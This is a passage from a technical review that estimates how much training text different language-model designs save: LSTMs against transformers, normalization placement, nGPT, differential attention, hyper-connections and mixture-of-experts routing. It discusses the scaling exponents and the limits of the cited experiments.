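| Child-scale, 10 million words | 251.6 | 160.5 | 139.0 | 1.4 |
| Child-scale, 30 million | 199.0 | 110.9 | 92.6 | 1.5 |
| Child-scale, 50 million | 185.5 | 95.2 | 78.4 | 1.6 |
| Child-scale, 100 million | 89.7 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 2.7 |
| Wikipedia, 10 million words | 338.0 | 178.8 | 152.1 | 1.4 |
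| Wikipedia, 30 million | 182.1 | 97.1 | 60.8 | 3.1 |
| Wikipedia, 50 million | 212.1 | 88.4 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million | 150.2 | 61.2 | 47.1 | 2.0 |

Perplexities can be compared only within a row, because each corpus has its own vocabulary and validation text. The models rank in the same order in all eight rows, and the gap between the 5-gram and the LSTM is always larger than the gap between the LSTM and the transformer.

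The child-scale rows are weak evidence of a growing lead, because most of the growth comes in the last row, where the perplexity of even the 5-gram model fell by half. Doubling the text cannot cause so large a drop in a 5-gram's perplexity. The 100-million-word corpus has a different make-up, with 62% written text and 22 million words of simple AI-generated stories, so its validation text was probably much easier to predict. The Wikipedia rows show no steady trend.

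With still less text, a transformer can do worse than an LSTM. Hu and colleagues trained models on 1, 5, 14 and 42 million tokens of newspaper text. On 1 million tokens, a transformer with GPT-2's design had a perplexity of 530, worse than the LSTM's 98 and a 5-gram model's 240. It was still last on 5 million tokens, at 183, but had the best perplexity on 14 million, with 37 against the LSTM's 59, and on 42 million, with 32 against 57.

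I wouldn't put much weight on where the lines cross. The transformer predicted pieces of words while the other models predicted whole words, with rare ones grouped into classes, so the perplexities are not strictly comparable. The transformer also had 124 million parameters at every corpus size, and Hu and colleagues did little tuning. At 10 million words, Yang and colleagues' smaller transformer, with 30 million parameters, beat a tuned LSTM. The reversal may mainly show that a large network with default settings does badly on a tiny corpus.

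### Grammar is a different contest

A model with a lower loss is not necessarily better at grammar. The usual test of grammar uses pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, where only one sentence is grammatical, and counts how often the model gives that sentence the higher probability. Random guessing scores 50%. BLiMP, a widely used collection, has 67 sets of 1,000 such pairs.

Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, used BLiMP to test whether a model can judge a construction that was absent from its training text. One of their filters removed every sentence in which a prepositional phrase modifies the subject, as in "A sketch of lights doesn't appear". A model trained on the remaining text could still work out the correct verb form by combining what it had learned about verbs and prepositional phrases elsewhere.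 Filtering reduced both architectures' accuracy only slightly, and the transformers generalized no better than the LSTMs, despite their lower perplexity. These are the same models as in Jumelet's comparison above. On the BLiMP sentences, which are artificial and unlike Wikipedia, the LSTMs had the lower perplexity.

Yang and colleagues tested LSTMs and transformers on four constructions that linguists regard as hard to learn from what children hear. After training on 10 million words of child-scale text, the LSTM averaged 64% accuracy and the transformer 60%. The LSTM still led at 30 million words, 65% to 63%, but the transformer led at 100 million, 75% to 72%. In a statistical model of the individual answers, accuracy also rose faster with corpus size for transformers. On Wikipedia text, however, the transformer led at every size. The gaps are small compared with the variation between constructions,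 so the results on child-scale text are at best weak evidence that the transformer overtakes the LSTM as the corpus grows.

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, scores on 34 sets of grammar tests varied more with the architecture than with the amount of text. One model trained on sentences annotated with their grammatical structure matched, on these tests, an ordinary sequence model trained on about 100 times as many tokens. Yet recurrent networks trained with such annotations had higher perplexities than the plain LSTM at all four corpus sizes. An architecture can therefore need about a hundredth of the text to reach the same grammar score but more text to reach the same loss, so the two comparisons should be kept separate.

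### A constant factor or a growing one?

If the transformer's scaling exponent is higher than the LSTM's, it saves more and more tokens as scale increases, and we can infer little about training on trillions of tokens from results on corpora of 100 million words.

An architecture's advantage can also shrink as the amount of training text grows. Hu and colleagues tested an LSTM variant designed to favor nested sentence structure. Its loss was 0.31 lower than the plain LSTM's after training on 1 million tokens, but only 0.01 lower after training on 42 million. The variant was also the larger network, so its design may not explain all of the early lead, but either way more text nearly closed the gap.

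Earlier studies disagree about whether the exponent depends on architecture. According to Gundlach and colleagues' summary, Hestness and colleagues in 2017 and Bansal and colleagues in 2022 found that it changed little. Neither study settles the matter for transformer language models. The 2017 study, published the year the transformer was introduced, used recurrent networks for language modeling, and the 2022 study dealt with machine translation. Droppo and Elibol in 2021 found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but in modeling speech sounds.

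Theoretical work often treats the exponent as a property of the data. On that view, rare patterns are hard to learn because any competent learner sees few examples of them. Two architectures should then have parallel curves if both can use the same patterns. Kaplan and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that LSTMs can use all the patterns transformers can. If progress increasingly depends on distant context, a network that uses it poorly will fall further behind.

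### The scaling experiment

Gundlach and colleagues tested this directly on language. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Both used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and sequences of 128 tokens. The transformers had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and included the refinements that had become standard since 2017. The wider transformers were also deeper. The LSTMs had 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and always a single layer.

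The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can determine which architecture does better, so they tuned it for each family. They tried eight rates in short runs at 11 model sizes, estimated the best rate from a curve through the results, and fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with model size. Each full run then used 40 tokens per parameter, more than the compute-optimal ratio, so that every model would train past the point where it was the best choice for its compute budget.

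For each architecture they took the lowest loss that any of its models had reached at each level of compute, from 10^16 FLOP upwards. They subtracted 1.9 as the unpredictable part of the text and fitted a power law to the rest:

LSTM: reducible loss = 39.7 / C^0.067

Transformer: reducible loss = 86.2 / C^0.093

Ten times as much compute removes about 14% of the LSTM's reducible loss and 19% of the transformer's. A transformer with roughly the 2017 components had an exponent of 0.089, so almost all of the change in slope came from switching from the LSTM to the transformer rather than from later refinements.

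Because the slopes differ, the compute-equivalent gain depends on where it is measured. It was 7.9 at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 at 2.5. At 2017 compute levels, it was about 77. Gundlach and colleagues compare that figure with earlier estimates of 20 to 50 and of 60.

They don't report token savings. If both architectures use the same ratio of tokens to parameters, the token saving is roughly the square root of the gain in compute efficiency.

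| Where the gain applies | Compute-equivalent gain | Calculated token saving |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss of 3.4 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| Reducible loss of 2.5 | 29 | 5.4 |
| 2017 compute levels | 77 | 8.8 |

On that assumption, the saving nearly doubles each time the LSTM's text grows tenfold, so the exponents matter far more than any single row of the table.

### How far to trust the exponents

The statistical error is at most 0.001 on either exponent, and assuming a floor anywhere between 1.6 and 2.2 instead of 1.9 makes little difference. The main uncertainty comes from the experiment itself.

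Much of the table is extrapolation. The largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, if compute is estimated as 6ND. According to the fitted line, an LSTM would need several times that much compute to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, and several hundred times that much for the gain to reach 77. If the gap between the exponents were 25% wider, and the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP stayed at the value Gundlach and colleagues measured, the gain of 77 would become about 140 and the token saving about 12. A gap 25% narrower would make them about 43 and 6.5.

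In the largest LSTM, 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters were in the vocabulary table, which stored 384 numbers (the model's width) for each of 50,257 entries. Only about 1.2 million were in the recurrent layer. In the largest transformer, about 16 million of the 29 million parameters were outside the vocabulary table. As the models grew, the transformers gained many more parameters for processing context than the LSTMs did. Part of the difference in slope may come from this way of scaling up, and that part need not persist in LSTMs large enough that the vocabulary table no longer holds most of the parameters.

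Gundlach and colleagues used one layer because two gave worse results at every size, with a lower exponent. But in Irie and colleagues' much larger LSTMs, perplexity fell from 69.9 with two layers to 64.9 with four, and got worse with more than four. The best design at 10 million parameters may therefore not be the best at a billion.

Training conditions favored the transformer in some ways and the LSTM in others. Corrections in the LSTM traveled back only 32 tokens, while the transformer could learn from all 128. But 128 tokens is a short passage, and longer ones would presumably have widened the transformer's lead. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found very little literature on scaling LSTMs. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap or even change the exponents. For example, when they removed dropout, which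 was part of the standard recipe for LSTMs, the loss of a small LSTM fell from 6.5 to 5.9.

Attention accounts for only part of the 7.9-fold gain, because that figure compares the LSTM with a modern transformer that includes later refinements. Without those refinements, the fitted curves give a gain of about 5.9-fold, or a 2.4-fold saving in tokens. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a gain of only about 2.2-fold, or a 1.5-fold saving in tokens. The experiment also excluded newer recurrent designs such as xLSTM, so the exponent of 0.067 applies to a traditional LSTM, not to recurrent models in general.

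Earlier studies with larger LSTMs found a smaller gap between the two architectures. At 10^17 FLOP, when the largest LSTM of Gundlach and colleagues had processed about 0.8 billion tokens, their fitted lines differ by 0.62 in loss. In the earlier studies, on a similar amount of text, the gap was 0.12 on LibriSpeech and 0.18 on the One Billion Word Benchmark. Some of that difference arises because those datasets consist of isolated sentences, which give a transformer little context to use. But the LSTMs in the earlier studies also had about a billion parameters and could train on the same text repeatedly, whereas those of Gundlach and colleagues were small. Much of the LSTM's apparent need for more text may therefore be a need for a larger network and more training.

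The compute exponent cannot distinguish between these explanations. In a Chinchilla-type formula with an exponent a for parameters and b for data, the compute exponent is ab / (a + b). The transformer's 0.093 would follow if a and b were both 0.186. Lowering just one of them to about 0.105 gives the LSTM's 0.067. If the LSTM's parameter exponent is the lower one, a large enough LSTM would learn about as much from a fixed text as a transformer, and only developers short of compute would see the growing token saving. If its data exponent is lower, the LSTM would fall further behind as the text grew, however large the model was. Irie and colleagues found that their first LSTM underfitted its training text, and doubling the width of a later version lowered the perplexity from 69.9 to 63.2. This suggests that the parameter exponent explains at least part of the deficit. Separating the two effects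 would require training LSTMs of many sizes, each on several amounts of text, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for transformers.

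## Did normalization and other changes inside the transformer save tokens?

Today's transformers differ from the 2017 design in where and how they normalize, how they represent word order, which nonlinear functions they use and how they combine each layer's output with the rest of the network. Tested one at a time, most of these changes cut the number of tokens needed by a factor of 1.1 to 2, but their combined saving is much smaller than the product of those factors. The largest claimed saving was a factor of 4 to 20, but later tests found a factor of 1.3 to 2. Several of the changes matter mainly because large models might fail to train without them, and token savings do not measure that benefit.

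### Why deep networks need normalization

Each transformer layer has two sublayers, attention and a small feed-forward network. A sublayer F adds its output to the vector x that the model holds for each token:

x ← x + F(x)

This running total, called the residual stream, gives the corrections computed in training a direct path back to the early layers. It also tends to grow. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider a simple case where every sublayer adds an independent vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up, so after 100 sublayers the stream has a length of about 10, and the next sublayer needs an output about that long to have a comparable effect. The growth can be much steeper in trained models.

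Uneven scales also slow learning, because the whole network usually shares one learning rate. Suppose the loss curves κ times as sharply in one direction as in another. The learning rate must be small enough not to overshoot in the sharp direction, which makes progress slow in the shallow one. Even at the best rate, each step leaves a fraction (κ − 1) / (κ + 1) of the error. If κ is 100, the error shrinks by about 2% a step and takes about 115 steps to fall tenfold, whereas if κ is 1, one step removes it. Normalization can bring κ closer to 1, and in single-pass training fewer steps means fewer tokens. The benefit in a real network is probably smaller, because the usual training algorithm, Adam, already adjusts the step size for each parameter.

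Two versions of the operation are common:

LayerNorm(x) = γ × (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x) + β

RMSNorm(x) = γ × x / √(mean of x²)

Here γ and β are lists of learned numbers, one for each entry of the vector. With γ at 1 and β at 0, LayerNorm turns (1, 3, 5, 7) into (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), and RMSNorm turns it into (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Multiplying the input by 10 changes neither result. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean, which makes it a little faster.

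### Where the normalization goes

The original transformer normalized after each addition (post-norm). Most later models normalize each sublayer's input instead (pre-norm), and some recent ones normalize both its input and its output (peri-norm).

| Placement | New value of x | Variance of the stream in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | Norm(x + F(x)) | roughly constant with depth |
| Pre-norm | x + F(Norm(x)) | grows exponentially with depth |
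| Peri-norm | x + Norm(F(Norm(x))) | grows roughly linearly with depth |

In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked these patterns in models with 1.5 billion parameters. With post-norm, a correction passes back through every normalization on the main path and can shrink along the way. Pre-norm keeps normalization off the main path but doesn't limit the size of what a sublayer adds. Peri-norm controls the size of each addition. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), the open models OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use peri-norm.

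Developers can also normalize inside attention. Query-key normalization rescales each query and key to a fixed length before attention compares them, so a score can't become large merely because the vectors are long. According to Franke and colleagues, Sun and colleagues used another variant in 2025, multiplying the output of each layer's normalization by 1/√l, where l is the layer's number, to counteract the growth of the residual stream.

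Kim and colleagues compared the three placements at three model sizes, training each model from five random starts on 30 billion tokens per run. The table gives the loss on a sample of web text. The last column shows how much less text the peri-norm model would need to match the pre-norm model's loss, estimated with the data term of the Chinchilla formula.

| Parameters | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-norm | Calculated token saving, peri-norm over pre-norm |
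|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.46 | 3.43 | 3.34 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 billion | 5.38 | 3.29 | 3.18 | 2.1 |
| 3.2 billion | 4.43 | 3.20 | 3.11 | 1.9 |

The post-norm models did so badly that a token ratio against them would mean little. A loss of 7.46 is a perplexity of about 1,700.

The advantage over pre-norm is probably overstated too. Kim and colleagues left diverged runs, mostly pre-norm ones, out of the averages, but the remaining pre-norm runs still varied widely. At 3.2 billion parameters, their scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, against 0.2 for peri-norm. If instability damaged some of the surviving runs, peri-norm would save less text compared with a pre-norm run that went well.

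Stable training and a lower need for text are separate benefits. A more stable method lets a developer use a higher learning rate, more layers or a longer run. The higher learning rate may save tokens, but more layers and longer runs don't necessarily do so. A crashed run wastes compute, but its text can be reused in the next attempt. Franke and colleagues found that their normalized model could use larger batches, processing more tokens in parallel at each step. That can shorten training time without reducing the amount of text used.

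### One component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues measured older and newer components separately by swapping one at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, trying several learning rates, and compared the compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them achieved.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
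|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm in the pre-norm position | RMSNorm in the post-norm position | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a version of Adam | Plain gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, pre-norm | LayerNorm, pre-norm | 1.09 |

Different schedules for lowering the learning rate changed the result by less than 5%. Because the model size was essentially fixed, these compute gains are close to token savings. But they describe very early learning, since a loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that a small gain can understate a component's value, and credit RMSNorm with making training more stable and reliable.

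Attention by itself ignores token order, so a transformer needs position encoding. The 2017 transformer added a fixed pattern of sine waves to each token's vector. Rotary encoding instead rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, so their score depends on the distance between them. This lets the model apply what it learns about two neighboring words anywhere in a passage. Some estimates put the gain from rotary encoding at 10–30%, and others put it as high as 70%. Gundlach and colleagues expect the gain to depend on sequence length, which was only 128 tokens in their experiments.

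GeLU and SwiGLU are activation functions, the nonlinear step in the feed-forward network. GeLU applies a fixed curve to one list of numbers. SwiGLU computes two lists, u and v, and returns u × v × sigmoid(v), so v acts as a gate on u, much as the gates in an LSTM control its memory. There is evidence that SwiGLU's advantage lasts in larger models. Loshchilov and Ginsburg (2026), in *Training nGPT*, compared it with squared ReLU, which has no gate, in models of 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU's lead in training loss grew from 0.4% to 1.0%. They estimate that a 1% lead makes pretraining 20–25% faster, minus up to 5% because each step is slower.

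### The normalized transformer

The boldest claim for normalization came from Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*. In their normalized transformer, every token's vector has length 1, and so do the vectors that make up the weight matrices, which the training program rescales after each step. All of them therefore lie on the surface of a sphere. A sublayer proposes another point on the sphere, and the token's vector moves part of the way toward it:

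x ← Norm(x + α × (Norm(F(x)) − x))

The learned numbers α set the size of the move. In the 1-billion-parameter model, they averaged about 0.20 for attention and 0.32 for the feed-forward network.

With contexts of 4,000 tokens, this model reached in 20,000 steps the loss that an ordinary transformer reached in 200,000 steps, or about 400 billion tokens. It needed about 4 times fewer tokens with contexts of 1,000 and 20 times fewer with 8,000. Each step took 80% longer at a context of 4,000, so the tenfold saving in tokens reduced training time by a factor of about 5.6.

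The number of tokens processed is a poor measure of the text needed here. OpenWebText, the training corpus, has only about 9 billion tokens, so the ordinary model must have gone through it about 44 times. By the fit of Muennighoff and colleagues, that is equivalent to training on about 140 billion fresh tokens, and the normalized model's 40 billion tokens are equivalent to about 37 billion. By this estimate, normalization reduces the text needed by a factor closer to 4 than 10.

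Franke and colleagues retested the normalized transformer with half a billion parameters and 5 billion to 70 billion tokens, less than one pass through a much larger corpus. They tuned the ordinary transformer's learning rate and batch size, and tuned the normalized one separately. The normalized model converged 1.8 times faster than a baseline without query-key normalization, but only 1.29 times faster than one with it, so adding query-key normalization alone gave much of the gain. These runs used contexts of about 2,000 tokens, for which the original results would suggest a reduction in tokens by a factor of between 4 and 10.

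They also built a version that needs less computation because it multiplies vectors by a constant instead of measuring each vector's length and dividing by it. This works because the lengths of random vectors hardly vary in a space with many dimensions. The model converged 1.4 times faster than the baseline with query-key normalization, and its steps took about 3% longer, compared with nearly 10% for nGPT. Removing normalization completely made training unstable. From 32 million to 1 billion parameters, the simpler version and the baseline had nearly identical scaling exponents, so the gain looks like a constant factor.

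Loshchilov and Ginsburg, both from the original team, have since tested the method on much larger models. These combine attention with Mamba-2, a recurrent design, and are mixtures-of-experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The largest uses 3.2 billion of its 30 billion parameters per token.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Baseline loss | nGPT loss | Calculated token saving |
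|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 88 billion | 1.644 | 1.588 | 1.7 |
| 4 billion | 215 billion | 1.433 | 1.393 | 1.6 |
| 14 billion | 560 billion | 1.283 | 1.249 | 1.7 |
| 30 billion | 1 trillion | 1.211 | 1.175 | 1.9 |

We can check the calculation in the last row, where the training curves show that nGPT reached the baseline's loss with about half the tokens. The gap in loss did not widen with scale, but the same gap corresponds to more tokens in a longer run because additional text lowers the loss more slowly.

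The baseline was strong, with settings recommended by colleagues who had built the series of test models. But the nGPT runs also used a modified optimizer and a different learning-rate schedule. The change to how Adam handles very small gradients (the correction signals for individual parameters) saved 15–20% of the tokens by itself, so the twofold saving came from all the changes together. That figure also refers to tokens processed, including repeats. The corpus held about 500 billion distinct tokens, so the baseline's trillion was largely repeated text, and the saving in distinct text was less than twofold.

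### Subtracting attention noise

Ordinary attention gives some weight to every earlier token, and small weights on many irrelevant tokens can drown out the useful ones. *Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a design that computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

weights = softmax(q₁ · k / √d) − λ × softmax(q₂ · k′ / √d)

Softmax turns scores into weights, as in ordinary attention; k and k′ are two separate sets of keys; and λ is a learned number. Weight that both sets give to irrelevant tokens cancels out. The design uses half as many attention heads as an ordinary transformer, which keeps the parameter count and computation about equal.

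With about 3 billion parameters, the new model needed 160 billion tokens to match an ordinary transformer trained on 251 billion, so the ordinary transformer needed 1.57 times as much text. These figures come from curves fitted to checkpoints from training runs of 360 billion tokens. The ordinary transformer already had RMSNorm and SwiGLU, so they can't explain the difference. The mechanism also seems to work as intended. When the models had to retrieve two of six facts planted in a 4,000-token passage, the new model's accuracy was 85%, compared with 55% for the ordinary transformer.

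In a second experiment, with models of up to 13.1 billion parameters, a differential model with 6.8 billion matched an ordinary one with 11 billion. This result is much weaker evidence about full-length training, because each model was trained on only about 10 billion tokens, less than one per parameter at the largest size.

### Several residual streams

In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the single residual stream with several parallel copies, usually four. Each sublayer reads a weighted sum of the streams and adds its output to each stream with a separate weight. Another set of weights mixes the streams. The model learns all these weights and can vary them from token to token. The sublayers stay the same size, so the extra arithmetic is negligible.

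Training converged 1.8 times faster over 500 billion tokens in a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active. In an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters, trained on the same number of tokens, the loss was 2.781 instead of 2.811, which I calculate as a token saving of a factor of about 1.6. The loss was slightly worse than the baseline's with a single stream and learned weights, so the benefit depends on having more than one stream.

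A different group found smaller gains at larger scale. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested the original design and a constrained version called mHC, which limits the mixing to keep signals from growing out of control. In a mixture-of-experts with 15 billion parameters, the original lowered the loss from 1.678 to 1.660. In one with 30 billion, mHC lowered it from 1.579 to 1.561. By the Chinchilla formula, a drop of 0.018 is equivalent to training on about 1.2 times as many tokens in a run of 100 billion tokens, and about 1.4 times as many in a run of a trillion.

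Zhang and colleagues report that frontier models have adopted hyper-connections, particularly mHC. mHC adds less than 1% to the arithmetic but 7–27% to training time, because the chips repeatedly move four streams in and out of memory. A simplified version without mixing matched mHC's loss and added only 2.4% to training time at the largest width tested.

The same experiments show that a change can make training more stable without saving tokens. At 30 billion parameters, mHC and a version without mixing reached the same loss. In a stress test of a 230-billion-parameter model at ten times the reference learning rate, mHC's gradients spiked to nearly 2 million, while the version without mixing stayed stable.

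### Why the gains do not multiply

If these improvements were independent, their savings would multiply, and peri-norm (1.9x), nGPT (2x), differential attention (1.57x) and hyper-connections (1.8x) would together cut the text needed about elevenfold. But nGPT already normalizes every sublayer's output, which is the main thing peri-norm adds to pre-norm.

Gundlach and colleagues measured how much the gains from separate changes overlap by reverting the modern transformer's activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule all at once. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times more compute-efficient than the reverted one. From their fitted scaling curves, they estimated a gain of only 1.33 times, though a comparison of individual training runs gave 2.7. From the LSTM to the modern transformer, the measured gain was 7.9 times, while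 multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7.

They suggest an analogy with a modern car that has a Ford Model T engine. It might run worse than the original Model T, because the rest of the car suits a different engine. Likewise, the loss from removing one component of a modern system reflects both the component's value and the harm from the mismatch. If several components depend on each other, adding up their separate losses counts the same harm more than once.

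In the hyper-connection experiments, the loss was 1.660 with learned weights for both reading and writing, and no mixing. Fixing only the reading weights raised the loss by 0.016, and fixing only the writing weights raised it by 0.018. Fixing both leaves an ordinary transformer, whose loss was 1.678, an increase of 0.018. The separate increases add up to more than this, 0.034, because neither kind of learned weight helps much without the other.

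Two changes can also overlap, so that using both helps little more than using one. Learned reading and writing weights lowered the loss by 0.018 without mixing, and unconstrained mixing lowered it by the same amount with those weights fixed. Using both lowered it by 0.021. nGPT's advantage was smaller over a baseline that already had query-key normalization, which fits the same pattern.

The combined gain also grows little with scale, because the compute exponents of the old-style and modern transformers are close, at 0.089 and 0.093. If that small difference is real, each millionfold increase in compute raises the modern version's compute-equivalent gain about 1.8-fold and its token saving, at a constant ratio of tokens to parameters, about 1.3-fold.

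## Do mixture-of-experts models need fewer tokens?

A mixture-of-experts model stores many more parameters than it uses for any one token. It usually needs about a quarter to half as many tokens as a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token, but more tokens than a dense model that stores the same number of parameters. Developers who choose the mixture that reaches a given loss with the least compute may not save any text, because that model has fewer active parameters and trains for longer.

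### How routing works

In most designs, the experts replace the feed-forward network in a transformer layer. Each expert is a feed-forward network of its own, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, write the layer's output as

output = sum of p(i) × E(i, x) over the k experts with the highest scores

where x is the token's vector and E(i, x) is what expert i computes from it. The router is a learned matrix that turns x into one score per expert, and softmax turns the scores into the probabilities p. Suppose four experts get probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. Only the first two experts run, and the layer adds 0.5 times the output of one to 0.3 times the output of the other. The remaining two take up memory but cost no computation for this token.

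The open model OLMoE-1B-7B has 16 layers with 64 experts each, and runs 8 experts in each layer per token. Each expert has three 2,048-by-1,024 matrices, or 6.3 million parameters in total. The rest of the parameter count follows from the model's published dimensions.

| Part of the model | Stored parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6,442 million | 805 million |
| Attention | 268 million | 268 million |
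| Vocabulary tables | 206 million | 206 million |
| Routers | 2 million | 2 million |
| Total | 6.92 billion | 1.28 billion |

The stored parameters help only if the router uses them. When Muennighoff and colleagues let a router train freely, it at first sent every token in the first layer to the same expert, and most of the others stayed almost idle. The usual remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

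penalty = N × sum of f(i) × P(i)

Here N is the number of experts, f(i) is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and P(i) is the average probability the router gives it. With 64 experts and one expert per token, the penalty is 1 if the load is even and 64 if one expert gets every token. The model with the penalty had a lower loss after only a few billion tokens.

Even with a balanced load, each expert learns from only part of the text. In OLMoE-1B-7B, the average expert processes one token in eight.

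### Equal computation or equal storage

Under the Chinchilla formula, the number of tokens a mixture-of-experts model needs depends heavily on how useful its extra parameters are. For a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and 130 billion training tokens, the parameter term is 0.324 and the data term is 0.317. A mixture-of-experts model could store 6.9 billion parameters while keeping 1.3 billion active. It would need as many tokens as the dense model if the extra parameters were worthless, but if they were as good as ordinary ones, the parameter term would fall to 0.184 and the model could reach the same loss with 3.7 times fewer tokens.

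Muennighoff and colleagues trained a dense model and a mixture with these sizes on 130 billion tokens each, with the same settings apart from the experts. The mixture matched the dense model's final performance with about a third of the tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, a dense model would need about 4.7 billion parameters to achieve the same saving, which is between the mixture's active and total sizes.

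The same figure implies that the mixture would perform worse than a dense model with 6.9 billion parameters. It would need about 35% more text to match the loss the dense model reaches after 130 billion tokens. It would still use only about a quarter of the compute, because each token takes less than a fifth of the operations.

This was a single pair of runs, and the formula's coefficients come from other data, so the 4.7 billion is only a rough guide. The threefold saving in tokens gave only a roughly twofold speed-up, because the mixture processed 23,600 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. In *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024) argue that comparisons at equal operations and equal tokens favor mixtures because they ignore the time chips spend communicating. When they compared models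 by time per training step, mixtures still did better at all three sizes, up to 29.6 billion parameters. Their objection concerns training time and money, and doesn't affect how much text a model needs.

### Early results and a misleading limit

By 2021, the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert, had trained 2 to 7 times faster than dense models, according to Muennighoff and colleagues. But it was an encoder-decoder, which processes a whole input before producing an output, so its speed-up may not carry over to the models discussed here.

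In 2022, Clark and colleagues fitted a scaling law to mixture-of-experts models of many sizes and concluded that experts stop helping beyond a certain model size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, attribute this conclusion to the fixed training set of 130 billion tokens. As a model grows on a fixed amount of text, the part of its loss due to limited parameters shrinks, which leaves less for experts to improve, while the part due to limited text remains. Very large mixtures and the dense models they are compared with are then both badly undertrained. Among the formulas compared in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), Clark's is the only one without a variable for the number of tokens, so it can't be used to calculate how many tokens experts save.

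Krajewski and colleagues varied the amount of training text from 16 billion to 130 billion tokens. They report that a mixture trained with 10^20 FLOP matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this advantage exceeds 40 times at 10^25 FLOP. These are by far the largest gains in this literature, but they are based on small models. The mixtures stored 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters, but only about 3 million to 86 million were active, because each layer had 64 experts' worth of capacity. Even the comparison at 10^20 FLOP requires a dense model trained with 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

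### Savings at equal active parameters

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for larger models. The team, which overlaps with Krajewski's, trained over 280 dense and mixture models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters, and adjusted the learning rate for both model size and number of experts. This adjustment matters because mixtures with more experts needed lower rates. Their formula has the Chinchilla form for any fixed number of experts, but the coefficients of the parameter and data terms change with that number.

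The table, calculated from those coefficients, shows how many tokens a mixture-of-experts model needs to match a dense model when both have 1 billion active parameters.

| Experts per layer | Total parameters | Tokens for the dense model | Tokens for the mixture | Calculated token saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 5 billion | 20 billion | 11 billion | 1.8 |
| 32 | about 19 billion | 20 billion | 8 billion | 2.5 |
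| 8 | about 5 billion | 100 billion | 40 billion | 2.5 |
| 32 | about 19 billion | 100 billion | 23 billion | 4.3 |

The last row is the least certain, because the largest 32-expert model had only 321 million active parameters and was trained on 16 billion tokens. For a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 130 billion tokens, the formula predicts that 8 experts cut the tokens needed by a factor of 2.5, close to the factor of 3 that OLMoE measured.

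OLMoE may have done slightly better because it has many small experts. At a fixed total size, smaller experts give the router more combinations to choose from. Splitting 8 experts into 32 improved OLMoE's scores on two benchmarks by around 10%, and using 64 added another 1–2%. Ludziejewski and colleagues used only full-sized experts, so the savings they found may underestimate those of newer designs.

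In *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) fitted a formula that includes expert size and covers mixtures with 104 million to 2.7 billion active parameters and up to 79 billion in total. For a model with 1 billion active parameters and quarter-sized experts, trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a token saving of a factor of 2.2 if the model stores 20 billion parameters instead of 2 billion. Replacing full-sized experts with quarter-sized ones in the 20-billion-parameter model saves a further factor of about 1.4. In the actual runs, though, the benefit of splitting experts leveled off at between four and eight pieces.

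The studies disagree about whether experts change the scaling exponents. In the fit by Ludziejewski and colleagues, the data exponent rises from 0.197 for a dense model to 0.265 with 32 experts, which would make the token saving grow indefinitely. Most of the gain is also in the data term. With 1 billion active parameters and 100 billion tokens, 32 experts lower the data term from 0.372 to 0.284 and the parameter term from 0.703 to 0.657. This looks odd for a method that adds parameters. A likely reason is that extra experts help more when there is more text to train them on, and a formula with separate terms for parameters and text can represent that only by changing the data term.

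Sarkar and colleagues use a single data exponent of 0.207 for all their mixtures and attribute the benefit to the parameter term. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) also recovers the dense exponents theoretically, measured against active parameters, and describes when extra experts mainly change the constants. Under both accounts, the token saving can grow over ordinary training lengths, because the same drop in loss takes more tokens to achieve in a longer run. They differ on what happens far beyond the tested range.

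### Savings at equal total parameters

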